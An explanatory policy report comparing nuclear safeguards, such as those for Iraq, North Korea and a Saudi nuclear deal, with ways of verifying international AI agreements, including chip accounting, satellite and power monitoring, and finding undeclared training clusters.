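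President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on August 24 for a 90-day review. He has said that it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition. Democrats introduced resolutions in both chambers to block the deal. On December 1 the Senate sponsors expected a vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to pass both.

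Unless Congress blocks the agreement, it takes effect automatically. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that this would happen later in December. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could still attach conditions to exports. The IAEA's Board must also approve the safeguards text before any joint nuclear work begins. The IAEA had received the text by mid-November, but no Board decision had been reported by early December.

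### North Korea without inspectors

Saudi Arabia will at least have ordinary inspections, but North Korea has none. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, let inspectors back into Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor a shutdown, and expelled them in 2009. The IAEA now follows the country's nuclear program mainly through satellite images.

Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that North Korea had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. He had previously reported that it was building another plant there and running one at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Satellite images can reveal such activity, but they cannot show how many centrifuges are under a roof or how highly they enrich uranium, so the IAEA can report that production is growing but not by how much.

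Knowing where to look also helps. In November 2010, North Korea showed the original Yongbyon plant to Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist. North Korea had installed the centrifuges in an existing building at a complex that foreign governments had watched for decades, and the IAEA had not known about them.

### Whether refusal is evidence

North Korea has tested nuclear weapons, so nobody needs to infer its intentions from its refusal of inspections. For other states, the value of a refusal as evidence depends on how much more often states with hidden programs refuse than states without them:

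*odds of a hidden program after refusal = odds before × (share of states with hidden programs that refuse ÷ share of other states that refuse)*

Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden program, or odds of 1 to 19. About a quarter of all non-nuclear-armed states have no Additional Protocol in force. If three-quarters of states with hidden programs had none in force, the lack of a protocol would triple the odds to 3 to 19, a chance of about 14 percent. That would justify giving the state more attention, but not accusing it of having a hidden program.

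The three-quarters figure is invented, and the real one is unknown. Libya, Syria and Iran all lacked an Additional Protocol when their secret programs came to light, which suggests that states with such programs tend not to join. But three cases is a small sample, and a government can also join and omit its secret work from its declarations.

A state's particular reasons for refusing the Additional Protocol matter more than the average across holdouts. Brazil has given much the same reasons for many years and lets Argentina, a former rival, inspect its plants, so its refusal is weak evidence that it is hiding anything. Saudi Arabia's refusal is more worrying because the crown prince has said his country would seek a bomb if Iran developed one, although it may simply want the same freedom as other holdouts.

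How a state responds to questions about a particular place is more telling than whether it has accepted the protocol. Before the protocol existed, South Africa let inspectors into every location they asked to see. Syria refused them access to three places linked to its bombed reactor.

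## What checks on declared data centers can and cannot show

Developers train an advanced AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. They link the chips into clusters, usually in large data centers. Governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI could agree to cap the amount of computing in a training run, or the number of chips each country may hold. Each government would then declare its data centers, and inspectors would check them.

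Inspectors might confirm that every declared data center ran only what its owner reported. The declaration would then be correct, but it could still be incomplete, because the country might have another cluster it had not declared.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of checking an AI agreement in a way that fits the Iraqi case closely:

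| What inspectors would need to establish | What went wrong in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Declared computing followed the rules | Little, since the declared fuel was where Iraq said it was |
| Known data centers did no undeclared computing | Iraq secretly made plutonium in a reactor that inspectors visited |
| There are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips | Iraq built Tarmiya and other plants at undeclared sites |

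The first two tasks lend themselves to bookkeeping. Inspectors could meter a data center's electricity, estimate how much computing its chips had done, and compare the estimate with what the owner declared:

*unexplained computing = computing estimated from power use − computing needed for the declared work*

An owner who used a quarter of the chips for a secret model would have to account for those chips. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run on computers they trusted and see whether the results matched. These methods are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

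Even perfect meters would measure only the buildings they were in, so they could not rule out a separate hidden cluster.

### The Iraqi lesson in AI governance

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews nuclear safeguards, the American-Soviet arms treaties and the nuclear test bans. Researchers had compared AI with nuclear weapons before, but Baker found no earlier work that looked closely at verification. He concludes that the safeguards system, which was designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen it.

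Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He finds no known major failure of the stronger system, which combines comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, though undetected programs would not appear in this record.

He also argues that governments have already accepted the kinds of burden an AI agreement would impose. Nearly all states disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states might also agree to disclose data centers. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centers at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards.

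Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. But he wants the first version to include legal powers that would let inspectors close its gaps quickly. Iraq's example supports this condition, because governments took six years after the Gulf War to agree on the Additional Protocol, and some still refuse it. If an AI agreement left out undeclared sites, governments might not correct it until after a similar failure, and might then need years to negotiate the change.

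### Proposals in late 2026

Governments have not yet negotiated an AI agreement that inspectors could verify. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should be kept away from bad actors.

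The independent checks come closest to inspection, but they apply to developers that are already known. None of the four guardrails provides for finding undeclared sites. The text could still change, and Britain's AI Security Institute has promised details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but negotiations may be difficult. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a tight timetable and a need to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions.

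The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither arrangement gives anyone a right to inspect a data center, declared or not. Both governments described the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November the American government said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

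Researchers have gone further than governments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on AI risks that cross borders. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between serving customers, safety research and developing more capable models. An independent auditor would verify the figures, and companies would then shift computing away from making models more capable. This is a check on declared computing. Larsen and Dean expect it to gain about a year, in which they want governments to set up a more durable system. One candidate they name, Plan A, would depend heavily on the completeness of declarations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the reasoning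 behind Plan A was that publishing new training methods would be safe because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored.

### The size of a hidden cluster

How large would a hidden cluster have to be? Regulators often measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is a common threshold. The total is a simple product:

*operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds*

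Suppose a government secretly sets up 30,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, is about this fast. If the cluster uses 40 percent of its capacity for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then:

*30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶*

Counting servers, networking and cooling, each chip needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

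Newer chips make the cluster smaller. For Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, reasonable round figures are 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and 3 kilowatts per chip with supporting equipment. Those figures assume that each number in the calculation takes up 16 bits. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, writes that Rubin is about 4.4 times faster with cruder 8-bit numbers. For a 100-day run at 40 percent of capacity, the requirements would be:

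| Chip | Chips for 10²⁶ operations | Power | Chips for 10²⁵ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 29,000 | 38 MW | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 7,200 | 22 MW | 720 | 2 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,600 | 5 MW | 160 | 0.5 MW |

The last row is probably too favorable to the cheater, because developers usually need more precise numbers for some steps of training. But a patient cheater could use fewer chips. About 2,000 Rubin chips using 16-bit numbers could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year.

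### How better methods shrink the cluster

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is enough to produce a very capable model. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released data on its own training in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. backslashN reports that the company later clarified that the figure includes training after the initial stage of learning from text.

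Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years:

*operations needed = operations needed today ÷ gᵗ*

Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 reduced the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about three. If this happened again in each of the next two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A hidden cluster of about 800 Rubin chips could then train it, even without using 8-bit numbers.

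This has a limit, because many improvements help much less in small training runs than in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. So a few dozen chips may never be enough, however good the methods become. Although a run of 10²⁵ operations is still large, this limit would not reassure inspectors much about a cluster of several hundred chips.

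Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. A lower threshold would bring more models at declared data centers under the rules, but in an international agreement, inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared clusters a tenth as large. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months, and a run of 10²⁵ operations on Rubin chips could be much smaller.

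backslashN calls the Anthropic figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing. Another commenter draws a narrower conclusion about Plan A, that hidden projects would be easier than its authors assumed and a pause could therefore not last as long. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, so its strongest ones may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

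Nesov's point is fair, but it is more reassuring about the present than about a long agreement. Some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are dangerous whenever they are developed, and better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to develop them in secret. A small cluster is less likely to let a cheater overtake other developers while they keep building larger models, but an agreement that held them back would give the cheater a chance to catch up.

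### Uranium and chips

Computing is harder to inspect after the fact than work with uranium, because it leaves no trace comparable to uranium particles. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions, and its owner can erase the files. If the owner also removed the chips, inspectors might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply.

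Finding undeclared chips would do little to show that they were used for banned work. Uranium enriched to 90 percent has so few civilian uses that a state has to explain why it has any. Advanced chips, by contrast, have many lawful uses, including scientific research and commercial AI, so a government could admit to an undeclared cluster and claim that its work was harmless. An agreement could avoid this argument by requiring states to declare every large cluster, whatever its purpose. Failing to declare one would then be a violation in itself, as it is with nuclear material.

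A trained model is a set of files that can be copied much more easily than plutonium. Once the IAEA had shipped Iraq's reactor fuel to Russia, Iraq no longer had it, but someone could copy a model before inspectors arrived. A hidden cluster could also start from a copy of a lawful model and train it further, which might take far less computing than training one from scratch. If inspectors found the cluster a year late, they could remove its chips, but copies of the model might remain elsewhere.

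In other ways, chips are easier to control. Uranium ore occurs in many countries, and Iraq even recovered uranium at a fertilizer plant. Only a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips. Nuclear accounts begin after mining and milling, but chip accounts could begin at the factory door. Chips are also separate objects that inspectors can count, with none of the measurement error that comes from weighing powders and liquids:

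*chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips counted at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed*

The chip count would have to be very accurate, because if factories had made a million Rubin chips, the 7,200 in a hidden cluster would be only 0.7 percent of the total. Companies lose, resell and scrap chips, and they sold many before any record-keeping for inspections began. Inspectors would therefore have to reconstruct an opening inventory, as they did in South Africa. Manufacturers' sales records would help, because the country under inspection would often have no control over them.

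A cluster also needs electricity and has to get rid of the heat. It draws power the whole time it is training a model, whereas an unfinished centrifuge plant can go for years using little power and giving off little heat.

### The cost of a separate supply chain

Checks on declared sites can make hidden work much harder, even if they never find any. Without them, a government could break an agreement in its largest data center, using chips, power and staff it already had. With good checks, it would have to obtain all of these separately and keep them apart from the declared system. Each purchase and new employee would be another chance for someone to notice.

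The nuclear record supports this argument. Iraq spent years and billions of dollars on separate enrichment plants, although its safeguarded reactor fuel offered a quicker way to a bomb. Inspections of that fuel helped keep Iraq on a slower route until the crash program of 1990, though they did not stop it from seeking a bomb.

A government could have a much shorter route to a hidden AI cluster, separate from its declared data centers, than Iraq had to a bomb. Iraq had to learn to enrich uranium, which took most of its program's money and time. The government would not need its own chip factory if it could buy finished chips through intermediaries or keep back some it already owned. Getting chips this way is closer to buying ready-made bomb material, which was the IAEA's greatest worry in Iraq. A country that makes its own advanced chips might leave part of its output out of its records.

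The argument is stronger for the largest training runs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A hidden run of that size would need about 325 megawatts of power and about 108,000 Rubin chips running for 100 days at 16-bit precision. A government would find it much harder to divert that many chips than the 7,200 it would need for 10²⁶ operations.

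## Ways to find undeclared AI clusters

A government first needs thousands of advanced chips to build a hidden cluster. The best evidence on how well outsiders can track chips comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken large numbers there. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had delivered the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Even the low figure is about ten times the 29,000 H100s that a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would need.

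### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege went missing or were on their way to China, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch AI lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents.

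At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in the gray market by the number of chips each one probably sold, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about what journalists and prosecutors missed. For the first estimate, Epoch AI assumed that they had detected about 25 percent of the diverted chips, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. It chose 25 percent partly by looking at detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

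Two earlier estimates are lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
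| Epoch AI | 2025 alone | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 190,000 to 1.3 million |

Smuggling continued into 2026, but its scale that year is less clear. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips named in the documents, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

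An AI agreement could create a stronger system than export controls. Reselling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and nobody has a general right to count chips there. But a government with a hidden cluster wouldn't help inspectors either, so the smuggling record is a good reason not to rely on sales rules alone.

### Chip accounts with random checks

Chip accounts would resemble the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Factories would register every chip they made, owners would report where each one was, and inspectors would check a random sample. Most of the entries would come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

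Outsiders can already use public records to trace many AI chips to their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. But inspectors can't tell which building a chip is in just from knowing who owns it.

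Random checks could do that cheaply. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and has secretly moved 7,200 of them to a hidden cluster. If inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

*p = 1 − (1 − 7,200 / 1,000,000)ⁿ*

About 415 checks would give a 95 percent chance of detection, assuming inspectors can identify each chip, so that an owner cannot show them the same one twice or substitute a dummy.

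The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is close to a real test. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count did not show where the other 50,000 or so were. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

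Random checks only work on chips that are on the list, just as the IAEA's tests of fuel assemblies only cover declared stores.

### Customs and supplier records

Customs records can expose chips that an importing country has not declared, much as export reports under the Additional Protocol can expose nuclear equipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

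Individual shipments are harder to trace. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. Shipping documents can give inspectors a company name and an address, but the totals are better for judging how much is missing.

The Malaysian gap was visible because China's own customs office recorded the imports. A government hiding a cluster could withhold such figures, and inspectors would then depend on records from the exporting countries. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Export records also miss chips that a country makes for itself. For now this matters mainly in China, where Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much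 AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Satellite and infrared images

Large AI data centers are easy to spot from above because they have rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites, and in November 2025 the project covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of that power (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). On December 3 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

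This is fast progress for a small group without secret sources, but the owners of these sites were mostly not hiding them. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, then studies it with satellite images and building permits. It found one group of Amazon data centers by searching a Mississippi county that a newspaper had mentioned.

Once the researchers have located a site, they can estimate its size quite well. They count the fans on the cooling equipment, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that calculate the chips' power use. Where other evidence was available for comparison, their estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

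The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists one of the data center's buildings as operational partly because moving cooling fans left colored streaks in an image. Coverage of China is still thin, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

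Images are most useful for checking what an owner has said. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's press releases. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

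Large data centers are much easier to find in satellite images than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe researcher Joshua Clymer's test of a program that recognizes data centers in these images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, but the result makes physical sense. A 10-megawatt data center needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size, while the equipment for a one-megawatt data center looks like what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs.

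An undeclared cluster of Rubin chips that performed 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would draw about 22 megawatts, so a satellite might well find it. One that performed 10²⁵ in the same time would draw about 2 megawatts and would probably look like any other commercial building. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if someone is, even clusters equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

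Infrared images can show whether a building is giving off heat. SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal satellite image of cooling systems and substations running at a Texas data center, detailed enough to show objects 3.5 meters across. The data center belonged to a bitcoin mining company, but the heat shows only that machines are running, not what they are computing. Satellite images of North Korea's enrichment plants have a similar limitation.

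### Electricity data

A training cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to utility records could search for large, steady loads. Iraq buried the power lines to its enrichment plant at Tarmiya, evidently because it worried about this kind of search.

The number of innocent sites such a search would turn up depends on its power threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to investigate one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of other commercial customers use about as much power. Bitcoin mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also draw power at a steady rate. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

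Utility records would not cover a site that generated its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. They conclude that a government might be able to generate that much power covertly. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and the government under suspicion may own the utility.

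### Inspecting a suspect site

Images and power data can only give inspectors a reason to visit. Their job at the site would be easier than a nuclear inspector's in one respect, because they need to establish only whether a large cluster is there. They can do that by counting server racks and measuring the power supply, without reading any files.

There is little experience with AI inspections, and the closest precedent is the checking of exported goods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the American government's Blue Lantern program, in which officials check the buyers of sensitive defense equipment before and after delivery. These checks depend on the seller's leverage, since a buyer who refuses one may get no more equipment.

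Complementary access under the Additional Protocol, which gives sites 24 hours' notice, would be the obvious model. That much notice works better for uranium, which leaves dust behind when it is moved, than for chips, so an AI agreement would need shorter notice or a right for inspectors to watch the exits while they wait. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors caught a convoy of enrichment equipment leaving by the back gate.

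### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Journalists have already learned about large Chinese AI projects from insiders. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that the AI company DeepSeek is planning. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the project, reported on the site more than a year before it could begin operating. The project was commercial, so these sources risked much less than they would have by exposing a secret state program.

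The number of insiders makes a big difference. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of telling inspectors, then:

*chance that at least one reports it = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If each of 200 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a cluster, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 50 people, it would be about 40 percent. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of a report from a group of 200 would fall to 18 percent. A small cluster needs fewer people, so it is harder to find through reports as well as through overhead imagery.

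Rewards and protection might make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that pays people who report financial fraud. In 2016 three whistleblowers exposed misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch and received $83 million. It's unclear whether money would work as well for someone whose family the exposed government could still reach.

Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and think they could be ready in less than a year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Nuclear inspectors got much of their best information from intelligence services, but often years after those services had found it.

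### The chance of finding a hidden cluster in time

No government has yet agreed to declare its AI clusters to international inspectors, so researchers have no past violations from which to calculate a detection rate. Epoch AI's 25 percent figure for smuggled chips is an assumption, and it applies to shipments rather than buildings.

The time inspectors have matters as much as their yearly chance of detection. Suppose that all methods together had a 25 percent chance each year of exposing a hidden cluster. If training took 100 days, the chance of finding the cluster in that time would be only about 8 percent. But the Federation of American Scientists says that most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build. If inspectors also had two years of construction to find the site, the chance would rise to 48 percent. Most of the opportunity therefore comes before the cluster does anything forbidden,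 while its owner is buying chips, hiring people and connecting power. A government that used an existing building would give inspectors less time.

### Six layers of verification

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six that would work largely independently:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical problems; the chip's maker may be untrustworthy |
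| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure how much computing took place | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
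| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement without the others. For the technical layers, this is still a goal, because researchers have yet to build or test many of the devices. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They describe whistleblower programs as ready to implement but say their effectiveness is unclear.

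The available layers are also the more useful ones for finding hidden clusters. A scientist or an electrician can report a building that is not on any list, but a network tap can monitor only the chips it is connected to, so the technical layers would also need a complete account of chips.

Combining methods would help less against small clusters, because the methods tend to miss the same sites. A smaller site has less cooling, uses less power and employs fewer people.

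Researchers have also given less attention to finding hidden clusters than to checking known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrated on stopping violations at monitored data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden clusters to be the first problem to become unmanageable as dangerous training runs need less computing power.

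### Old chips, scattered chips and military sites

Chip accounts would be weakest at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner. An opening inventory would also have to include parts, because counting only finished chips would miss some of what a country could soon assemble. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled unfinished processors and memory before American controls took effect.

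A hidden reserve of chips should become less of a problem as old chips wear out and factories make new ones. If the world's stock doubled every year, a reserve that began as 1 percent of it would be about 0.1 percent after three years. But better training methods would let its owner do more with the same chips, so a reserve that was harmless at first might later be enough to train a dangerous model.

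If developers learn to train large models across many small sites, each site could be too small to see, and inspectors would have to rely on chip accounting and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialized AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used for violations.

Military sites would probably be the hardest issue to settle in negotiations. Governments will not readily admit foreign inspectors to them, and some sites have their own power supply and good reasons for secrecy. An agreement could require a government to declare how many chips its armed forces hold without saying what the chips are used for. Safeguards agreements make a similar allowance for uranium in submarine reactors. If the armed forces were allowed enough chips for a major training run, though, their sites would be the natural place to hide one.

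### An AI counterpart to the Additional Protocol

An agreement that covered only declared data centers would leave inspectors without the right to use most of these methods. A counterpart to the Additional Protocol would supply it:

| Part | What nuclear inspectors have | What AI inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wider declarations | Reports on buildings, research, manufacturing, exports and future plans | Reports on every large data center whatever its use, chip and server production, sales, exports and planned sites |
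| Access on suspicion | Complementary access to resolve a question | Visits within hours to any place that might hold a large cluster |
| Outside information | Permission to use satellite images and governments' intelligence | The same, with a protected channel for whistleblowers |
| Revision | A Board that can update equipment lists | A yearly update of chip types and size limits |

The duty to report a new data center should begin when its owner decides to build it. Iran's disputes with the IAEA show what can happen if the deadline depends on a later step that the state controls. An early deadline would also make an unreported construction site a violation before any chips arrived.

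The minimum size of cluster that states should have to declare is less obvious. One draft agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, but no satellite could find clusters that small. A low limit could still be useful, because if an informant exposed a small undeclared cluster, the failure to declare it would itself be a violation. The inspecting body would have to admit that it could not search for every cluster above the limit.

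That body would also need staff able to question the intelligence it received, as the IAEA did with the forged Niger documents. A suspected state should get a chance to answer, unless the delay would let it move the chips.

### Secrecy, false accusations and cost

Wasil and colleagues expect governments to object that inspections are intrusive and that inspectors might steal a company's models or learn military secrets. Baker and colleagues take this objection seriously, and add that verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and letting both sides examine the monitoring devices. Inspectors looking for hidden clusters don't need to see a model, because they can count racks and measure power. Inspections can still help an enemy choose targets, as Iran has complained. A list of a country's largest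 data centers would be useful to an attacker, although satellites can already find most of them.

False accusations are a bigger danger in a broad search than in a narrow one. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold an AI cluster, and two of them do. A screening program that flags 90 percent of hidden clusters and 1 percent of other buildings would probably flag both clusters, along with about 100 other buildings. If inspectors then applied a second, independent test of the same quality, such as checking power records, about one false alarm would remain, along with probably at least one cluster. Accusing a government on the basis of a satellite image would therefore be reckless, but inspectors could reasonably ask about a building that two kinds of evidence point to.

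The cost would depend mostly on how small a cluster inspectors had to find. Random checks on a million declared chips would take at most a few hundred visits, and only about a thousand data centers exceed 10 megawatts. Searching for 100-kilowatt clusters would mean sorting through millions of buildings. Governments could reasonably pay to search for large clusters and rely on chip accounts for smaller ones.

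Technical methods also do little to make governments agree. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this criticism of Plan A, the proposed agreement under which monitors would watch every large cluster. It cites the plan's own estimates of a 3 to 15 percent chance that the agreement happens and, if it does, about a 48 percent chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Better verification cannot create the political will for an agreement, though supporters can answer that it makes one easier to accept.

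The risk that an agreement will collapse is a reason to develop detection methods that don't depend on it. If inspectors had to leave, governments would still have their satellites and informants, but the chip accounts would immediately start to go out of date, as the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium did after June 2025.
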